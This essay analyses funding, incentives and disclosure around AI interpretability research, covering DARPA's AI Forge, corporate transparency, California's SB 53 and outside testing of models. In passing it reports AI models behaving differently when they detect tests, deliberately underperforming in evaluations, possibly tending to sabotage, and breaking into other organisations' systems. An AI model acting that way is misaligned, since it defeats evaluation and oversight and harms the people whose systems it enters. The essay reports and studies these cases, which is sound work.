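Ordinary testing has trouble with rare failures too. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in 100 million, a tester needs about 300 million conversations without a failure. Even then, the result is unreliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. By looking inside the model, researchers might find the cause of a failure without waiting for it to happen.

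So far this is mostly a hope. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against most of its critics but admits that he has no success story on safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise. Anthropic's later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to a success. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested revealed misbehaviour that the tests had missed, although finding one hidden fault is much easier than showing that none are left.

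Companies also have less to lose from a disaster than the public does. If research would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $1 billion on average to society. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so the same research is worth at most $100 million to its shareholders. They might sensibly refuse to pay $200 million for it, even though it is worth five times that to society.

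### Research without a paying customer

Companies already pay for some useful research, such as work on cheaper monitors, and they have good reasons to pay for tools that find bad training data or make models invent fewer facts. A charity that funded more of this research would often be paying for work the laboratories would otherwise fund themselves.

Checking other people's explanations is much harder to sell. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 published competing peer-reviewed explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. If experts can disagree about a small network, a regulator should be cautious about accepting a company's account of a large one. But a company gains little from paying someone to prove its explanation wrong, particularly if the tool based on it works well enough.

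Interpretability tools that developers use only to check a model, and not to train it, are also hard to sell, because a company would have to pay for them without using them to improve its product. Outsiders could hold the tools instead, but they would need money and access to the model.

Complete reverse-engineering also lacks an obvious buyer. Laboratories have shifted towards methods that do well on measurable tasks, which should waste less effort. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers may do the extra work of looking inside models, get worse results than simpler methods on the chosen measure, and then have to drop work that might have led to real understanding. The danger depends on who chooses the measure. Google DeepMind's team chose tasks related to safety, but a manager who measured success by customer complaints would soon drop any search for rare faults.

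DARPA, the US military's research agency, argues more broadly in *AI Forge* (2026) that many problems in military AI "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so receive too little money. DARPA was always likely to reach that conclusion in a paper introducing its own research programme for universities, but the problems it lists are specific. For example, it wants explanations that predict how a model will behave under stress. It also wants automated explanations to be checked continuously, because a fluent but false explanation could lead operators to trust a system too much.

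Some of the listed problems do have commercial customers. DARPA wants to know why an AI agent took a particular series of actions, and OpenAI and Anthropic needed to know the same about their own models after those models broke into other organisations' systems. Another problem on the interpretability list is to explain, without access to the model's internals, failures that build up over many steps. Solving it would help buyers who can't see inside the model. But this is black-box research, so a government's interpretability budget may overstate its spending on white-box methods.

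### Whether understanding models speeds up AI

Some people doubt that the public should want more interpretability research. They worry that it is *dual-use*, meaning that the knowledge that makes models safer also makes them more capable. If so, subsidizing the research could bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. This worry grows with the commercial case for interpretability, since a company that profits from understanding its models will probably use some of that understanding to make them more capable.

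In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the AI safety researchers Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) describe three ways interpretability could speed up AI progress. It could directly reveal a better design, suggest an idea that others develop, or provide tools that let engineers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked. They had found very few gains of any of these kinds, and knew of only two papers that presented more capable designs and gave interpretability as a core motivation. But they thought this might mean only that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to be useful for anything, including safety.

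One researcher they consulted thought that aligning a model might require understanding models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that much understanding to bring massive gains in capability. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* similarly described the theory of neural networks as "all one tech tree", without separate branches for making AI powerful and making it safe. Stephen Casper disagreed, pointing out that making a network more interpretable usually makes it worse at its task. Another commenter also disagreed, noting that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing interpretability research should help safety more in relative terms.

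Amodei revived the argument in a 2025 essay when he wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. One LessWrong reader had doubted that interpretability would improve capabilities much compared with direct work on them, but thought Amodei's plan might be a reason to reconsider. Another complained that the essay embraced a short-term capabilities advantage while presenting the work as safety research.

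The evidence so far mostly supports the view that the gains have been small, though it is less reassuring than it was in 2023. Potts lists several improvements that came from studying models' internals. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new way of visualising an image model to find a design that set a record. But he counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, which makes the list longer. The clearest case in language models is still the influence of research on induction heads on H3 and Hyena. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the H3 and Hyena papers probably wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer, and no public evidence has contradicted this since.

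The more recent commercial successes also did little to make models more capable. Cheaper monitoring doesn't change the underlying model. Goodfire's work on hallucinations reduced invented facts but left benchmark scores about the same. A more reliable product may still earn its developer more money to spend on the next model, but so may anything else that attracts customers, such as good customer service.

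There are two reasons not to be too reassured. Laboratories keep their most valuable training methods secret, so outsiders might not know if interpretability had contributed to one. Hobbhahn and Chan also point out that a few discoveries account for most of any field's impact. Even many harmless publications are therefore weak evidence that another won't make models ten times cheaper to run.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They consider detection methods such as probes fairly safe to publish. They worry more about basic discoveries that could change how people design or train models. This is awkward for funders, because companies will often pay for detection themselves, while the basic science that most needs public money is also the most likely to speed up AI.

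Secrecy also has drawbacks. In the replies to the 2023 post, a commenter quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. A company could also easily abuse a policy of withholding risky discoveries, because it would already want to keep secret the findings most likely to improve a rival's model.

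### Proposals for public money and access

Several American proposals from 2025 called for government support of interpretability, mostly on the grounds that it would keep the United States ahead in AI. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about access to model internals. At the time, research on the internals of reasoning models focused on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to those of its own models.

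Bau and colleagues proposed expanding the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform based at Northeastern University. Researchers send their code to the computers that hold a model, and the code reads or changes the model's activations. The developer can keep its weights private, monitor what the researchers do and limit how much they download. They also asked for public computing power for interpretability and a working group on technical standards at NIST, the US standards agency.

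This is a good proposal because outsiders can't check a closed model's internals without access, however much money they have. But it depends on developers agreeing to take part or a government requiring them to. Wider access would also help the writers' own organisations. Bau directs the platform, McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist, and another of the four, Sarah Schwettmann, co-founded Transluce. OpenAI has since invited Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models from inside the company, but that arrangement doesn't help university laboratories that weren't invited.

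*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, concentrates on creating demand. It recommends research grants, prizes, and agreements under which AI companies and interpretability researchers would work with federal agencies to look for security weaknesses. It also suggests tax credits, which would be the least efficient of its ideas if they rewarded research that companies would have done anyway.

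The memo's more promising suggestions would make the government a customer. In an *advance market commitment*, a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if someone develops one that meets an agreed standard. For example, a government could promise to buy a tool that finds hidden faults in a set of models prepared by its own experts. The memo also proposes that agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work, and that they count the risk of not understanding a system as part of its cost.

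The government would need to rank systems by interpretability to do this fairly, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult. A poor ranking could make things worse by rewarding companies for labelling millions of features that don't help anyone find dangerous faults. A prize for finding hidden faults would at least reward the skill needed to make systems safer.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan adopted part of this agenda. According to Breaking Defense, the plan said that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. That programme became AI Forge.

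### What funders had paid for by late 2026

AI Forge has drawn plenty of interest, but its projects are small. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could do. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. For the first round, the AI Forge forum set a limit of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs. At that limit, the $150 million Goodfire raised in February 2026 would have paid for 100 projects. In August the forum's website listed 129 institutions and no active projects.

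The programme expects researchers to release their results under open-source licences. This is sensible for publicly funded research because it spreads the benefits as widely as possible, but they will also reach companies in China, which fits poorly with the argument about American leadership. The one-year limit is harder to defend, because some of the most neglected questions may take much longer to answer, and a team that has to demonstrate something within 12 months will probably choose a problem close to those companies already work on.

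AI companies also helped to choose the problems. DARPA drew up its list after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading developers and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA tells companies on its *AI Forge* page that the programme will let them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". The companies' involvement should make the research more practical, but it also gives them a chance to have the public pay for work they would otherwise have funded themselves. However, DARPA says it wants to complement commercial research, and it hopes companies will invest in these problems themselves once the early risk has gone.

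An earlier US National Science Foundation grant gave Northeastern University $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that gives researchers access to the internals of AI models. This seems like a better use of public funds than another grant for probes, because many researchers can use the same platform and companies have little reason to build one for their critics.

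Charities have also funded work close to the public's main concern. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered $300,000 to $1 million for research on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models. The organisation's broader programme on trustworthy AI offered up to $5 million per project. Anthropic now has its own reasons to study misbehaviour that its models don't put into words, so some of this research might have happened without charitable funding. Independent researchers can still contribute by testing several companies' models and checking whether the companies' own tools work.

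By November, AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a second set of problems that came closer to worst-case assurance. The interpretability problems were now to predict failures early and establish their causes. A new part of the programme, on assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Another DARPA programme, CLARA, sets a much higher standard. In *CLARA Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), assurance means that people can verify a system with automated logical proofs and understand the result. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, and a company that can sell its model without such a proof has little reason to pay for the attempt.

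## Why companies may understand their models and not tell

A company that has paid to understand its model can still choose what to tell outsiders. Companies publish a lot about their models, including some findings that embarrass them, but they benefit more from publishing some kinds of findings than others.

### What a firm gains and risks by publishing

A firm that publishes what it knows about its model may win trust and customers. Publishing also attracts researchers who want credit for their work, and it may persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary. But a finding can also reveal a trade secret, help a rival, provide evidence for a lawsuit or make the firm look bad. Whether the firm benefits from publishing depends on what it has found.

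| What the firm has found | Reasons to publish | Reasons to keep quiet | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research method that works on open models | Recruits, reputation | Rivals can use it | Publish |
| A fault it has fixed | Trust | Some embarrassment | Publish when convenient |
| A serious fault it can't fix | Warning customers | Lost sales, lawsuits, help for attackers | Stay silent or vague |
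| A cause in its training data | Helping other developers | Trade secrets, copyright claims | Describe it in general terms |
| A way to train more capable models | Scientific credit | Rivals catch up | Keep it secret |
| No sign of danger | Sales, lighter regulation | Very few | Publish promptly |

The published record will therefore look more reassuring than the full one, even if every statement in it is true. Commercial value makes this worse, since a company has a reason not to share a result that is valuable because rivals lack it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a fund for public causes, says the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit.

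Economists have a well-known argument that firms should end up disclosing what they know. Suppose a model is worth between $0 and $100 to a buyer, depending on its hidden condition, with every value equally likely. A firm that has examined its model can prove the value or say nothing, but it can't lie. If buyers know that every firm has looked, firms with models worth more than the $50 average will disclose the value. Buyers will then assume that a silent firm's model is worth $25 on average, so firms above $25 will disclose too, and so on until almost none stay silent.

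The argument fails if buyers don't know which firms have examined their models. Suppose only half have. Then about 71% of the silent firms never looked, their models are worth $50 on average, and buyers will value a silent firm's model at about $41. A firm that looked and found a value below $41 does better to say nothing. Interpretability is similar, because outsiders rarely know which probes a company has run or which features it has examined. If companies had to list their internal tests, even without the results, it would be harder for them to stay silent about bad results.

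### Explanations that stayed inside the company

Knowledge can also stay inside a firm when nobody is trying to hide it. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use tools for explaining models, and the others discussed how their organisations used such tools. The tools mostly helped engineers debug their own models. Of the study's eight examples, five served engineers, three served other staff, such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

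Many of the organisations wanted to explain decisions to those people but didn't trust the explanations enough. The tools often picked up coincidental patterns, so experts had to check the results. One insurer hoped to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, but the calculation was too slow and mostly picked out unusual drivers who resembled nobody else. Three organisations also raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can reveal something about the data behind a model.

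These interviews are dated. They took place years before ChatGPT, and nobody interviewed reported using a method that explains a whole model. Some later research points the same way, though. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommendation systems, cites the finding that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging. It also cites Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists often trust explanation tools too much and misuse them. A company that passed such explanations on to customers might unintentionally mislead them.

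### Secrecy as a business model

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that some companies profit because outsiders can't see how their models work. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model that has three rules. The simple model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A company can charge for COMPAS, but it would struggle to sell three rules that anyone could copy.

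COMPAS is an example of a model that its owner understands but doesn't disclose. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that a person could follow the calculation if the owner published it. Rudin points out that the company isn't harmed by its own mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because somebody mistyped an answer. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

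Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, replied that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered that this access doesn't extend to the people being scored. In Wisconsin, a defendant's report stated only that the calculation was proprietary. An AI company could likewise brief its business customers thoroughly without informing the public.

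The same exchange showed how partial disclosure can mislead. Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed an equation in which age had a simple proportional effect on the score for violent crime. Rudin and colleagues found that data from Florida didn't fit it, and the company replied that the equation was only an informal description. Rudin's side also had to clarify that the violent crime score uses at most 26 of the 137 answers collected, which reduces the chance of an error in a relevant answer from about three in four to 23%. Neither side would have needed to argue about this if the full formula had been public.

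Northpointe was by then trying to publish its model under a patent, which would let it keep charging for the tool. AI laboratories could patent some of their methods too. But a patent protects only against copying, so it wouldn't make them more willing to publish findings that might lead to lawsuits or drive away customers.

Other replies to Rudin defend opaque models on their merits. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an interpretable one scored 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor built only from explanations of the opaque model scored 0.895, so the explanations conveyed most of what the opaque model had learned. Other evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which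 interpretable models were only slightly less accurate.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, *Hastings Center Report*, 2025) argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors use a system accurately and justify their decisions. A harder problem is that interpretable models may not scale up. Nobody can replace Claude with three rules, for example. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what anyone should do if interpretable models don't scale and explanations added afterwards don't work either.

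Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This might remove some credit scores from the market, but it would hardly affect chatbots. Her milder proposal would require a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The company would have to try the alternatives, and buyers would learn whether they gained any accuracy by accepting a secret model, without seeing the model itself.

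### What happens when explanation is compulsory

Requiring companies to explain their models might seem certain to help consumers. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use a mathematical model to show how it could hurt them. Two firms sell an AI product, such as automated lending. A regulator chooses how fully they must explain its decisions, from *ξ* = 0 for no explanation to *ξ* = 1 for a full one. The firms then choose their quality and after that their prices. A consumer's benefit from buying is

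*V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*|

Here *V* is the product's basic value, *q* its quality, *θ* how much this consumer cares about quality, and *p* the price. The last term is the consumer's loss from a poor explanation, where |*x* − *e*| measures how badly the firm's way of explaining suits the consumer and *t* measures how much that matters. A firm's profit is *pd* − *βq*², where *d* is its share of consumers and *βq*² is the cost of quality.

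In the model, explanations cost nothing to produce, don't make the AI less accurate and don't help anyone copy it. Every consumer buys from one of the two firms. These assumptions rule out the usual objections to explanation, so the harm must have another cause.

It comes from competition. Suppose the firms offer equal quality but explain in very different ways, so that each suits different consumers. Let *t* be $100, and let quality cost each firm $1 per consumer in the market. In the model, each firm then charges $100 × (1 − *ξ*) and serves half the consumers.

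| Explanation level *ξ* | Price | Each firm's profit per consumer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $49 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $24 |
| 0.96 | $4 | $1 |
| 0.98 | $2 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | −$1 |

As explanations improve, consumers care less about which firm's method suits them better, so the firms have to compete on price. Consumers gain from this until *ξ* passes 0.98. Beyond that point, the firms lose money and leave the market, and consumers have no product. Under Mohammadi and colleagues' formula for an unregulated market, each of these two firms would choose a level of 0.96. Each would hold back a little information, even though providing it is free, to protect its remaining profit.

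The result depends on the two products differing mainly in their explanations. If consumers choose mainly by quality, one firm can sell a better product at a higher price, and both can explain everything and stay in business. AI laboratories are closer to that case because they compete mostly on what their models can do. In a real market, one firm would also probably leave before the other, and the remaining firm could then raise its price. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that requiring explanations generally makes society better off, as long as the regulator doesn't always insist on the maximum.

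The model covers explanations that consumers want, such as why a lender refused them a loan. But if a laboratory finds a tendency to sabotage in its AI model, telling customers would make the product less attractive. Competition might push firms to explain individual decisions without giving them a reason to disclose such a fault.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

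The fall is partly due to changes in the Index, which used new criteria and added some less open companies, such as Alibaba. But companies that were already in it also scored lower. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Google and Anthropic lost between 2 and 6. Some had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used, but in 2025 it did not.

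The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that some customers reward openness. But the largest laboratories, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, commercial pressure leads them to disclose only about as much as they need to stay away from the bottom.

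The Index covers everything from energy use to sales policies, so it is only indirect evidence about interpretability. But training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about, and it is often where a fault begins. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford's scoring of the company, gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquired the data for Claude 4. The description lists "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" along with licensed, purchased and generated data. That is a fair summary, but nobody could use it to trace a fault the way Goodfire did with Ai2's published data. Companies also have legal reasons to be vague. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

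Laboratories publish more about their models' behaviour. A *system card* is a document that a laboratory publishes with a model to report the model's tests and risks. Anthropic published the finding that Lindsey cites about Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning in that model's card, even though the finding makes the model look harder to monitor. In October 2026 the company also released a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, about unintended actions Claude took during tests and in the company's own use.

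Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for anyone to repeat even their ordinary tests. Analysis of a closed model's activations is even harder to repeat, because only the company has them. The company also decides which internal findings to include, and readers can't tell what it left out.

A company's first account of an incident may also be too favourable to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety grounds. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this claim, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter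 better. Anthropic corrected its account largely because it kept investigating and published the results, which a less open company might not have done.

Laboratories are most generous with their tools. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and in 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing circuits in open models. University researchers can use both without paying for the training themselves. But they can't use Anthropic's software on Claude without access to Claude's activations. Releasing tools brings a company recruits and goodwill at little risk, so it is a poor guide to what the company would do with a damaging discovery about its main product.

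Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a newer kind of disclosure that the company plans to repeat every year. In the foreword, its president, Daniela Amodei, promises the public "an honest accounting" and says she doesn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report measures progress towards five goals. It devotes only three pages to the first, solving the technical problems of AI safety, which leaves little room for evidence from inside the models. The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board adds closing comments, but the company chose the goals and wrote the assessment.

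Daniela Amodei also says on the *Public Benefit Report* web page that building safe and accountable AI isn't "a competitive differentiator". Her brother Dario hoped in 2025 that interpretability would give the company a unique advantage. The two statements are compatible, because safety could be everyone's duty while a particular tool gives one firm an advantage. But they suggest opposite policies on publication, because a firm should publish a finding if it sees it as part of a shared duty and keep it private if it sees it as an advantage.

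### What the law requires

Amodei has long favoured a light legal requirement to disclose safety practices, and California now has one. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model (one trained with an enormous amount of computing power), they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may withhold trade secrets. The law doesn't require them to study the model's internals or to let evaluators do so.

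SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer whose probes had revealed a serious danger would take a legal risk by publicly denying it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities, including one their company has ignored. However, requiring a company to be truthful about the dangers it knows of, without requiring it to look for them, gives a cautious company a reason not to look.

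Developers also write their own frameworks. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. He counts Anthropic's support for SB 53 among its costly contributions to safety and says the company argued for a stronger version. Yet a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. The draft also contained some stronger rules, so it doesn't show that the company has turned against disclosure.

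In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most powerful models and publish a summary where necessary, so officials may learn things that the public doesn't. The code also asks signatories to help monitor a model after release by giving some independent evaluators access to its most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but it doesn't list access to the model's activations.

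The AI Act itself goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through technical means, including source code. This could plausibly cover activations, though the Commission would need staff who knew how to use them. So far the code's effect on public disclosure looks small. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as their usage policies.

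### Who may look inside and who pays them

Without a legal right to inspect a model, outsiders depend on the company's permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access OpenAI gave to organisations that tested its models before release. Some received early versions, versions without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, which helped them spot models that deliberately underperformed. The post doesn't mention access to weights or activations. These testers could therefore read what a model wrote about its aims, but they couldn't use white-box methods to check whether it was true.

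The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. Under the contract excerpts in the post, the testers' own work is confidential, as is anything an unreleased model produces. Some of these precautions are reasonable, because a report on how to misuse an unreleased model could do harm. OpenAI has also approved several detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5. But readers see only the reports OpenAI approved, so they cannot tell whether it had any softened or blocked.

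OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. But a tester that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, as Goodfire does in its work for OpenAI. Rudin compares the sellers of secret risk scores with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits paid testers even better, because the agencies earned their fees from the firms whose products they rated.

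The company's own researchers have a subtler conflict of interest. haleymoller points out in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that an Anthropic research post about emotion concepts in Claude had a "Try Claude" button at the top. Without accusing anyone of faking results, haleymoller argues that interpretability research often combines two claims, that a mechanism exists and that the company can therefore understand and control its model. The first can be true without the second. Finding a pattern for desperation inside Claude, for example, doesn't show that the company would notice every other pattern that matters.

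haleymoller also cites research on outside access, which found that people without it abandon questions that require a view of the internals. This may be the most damaging effect of secrecy, because nobody can point to the study that nobody did. The essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a publication that scrutinises people who explain AI, so its author has something to sell too. That matters less than it would for a laboratory, since anyone can check the argument by reading the same posts.

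Even an unusual corporate structure doesn't guarantee outside review. The trust that helps choose Anthropic's board has the authority to request an external review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August 2026 report (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so they are well placed to choose a reviewer who doesn't depend on Anthropic for future work. They could also insist that the reviewer be allowed to see the model's activations and publish without the company's approval.
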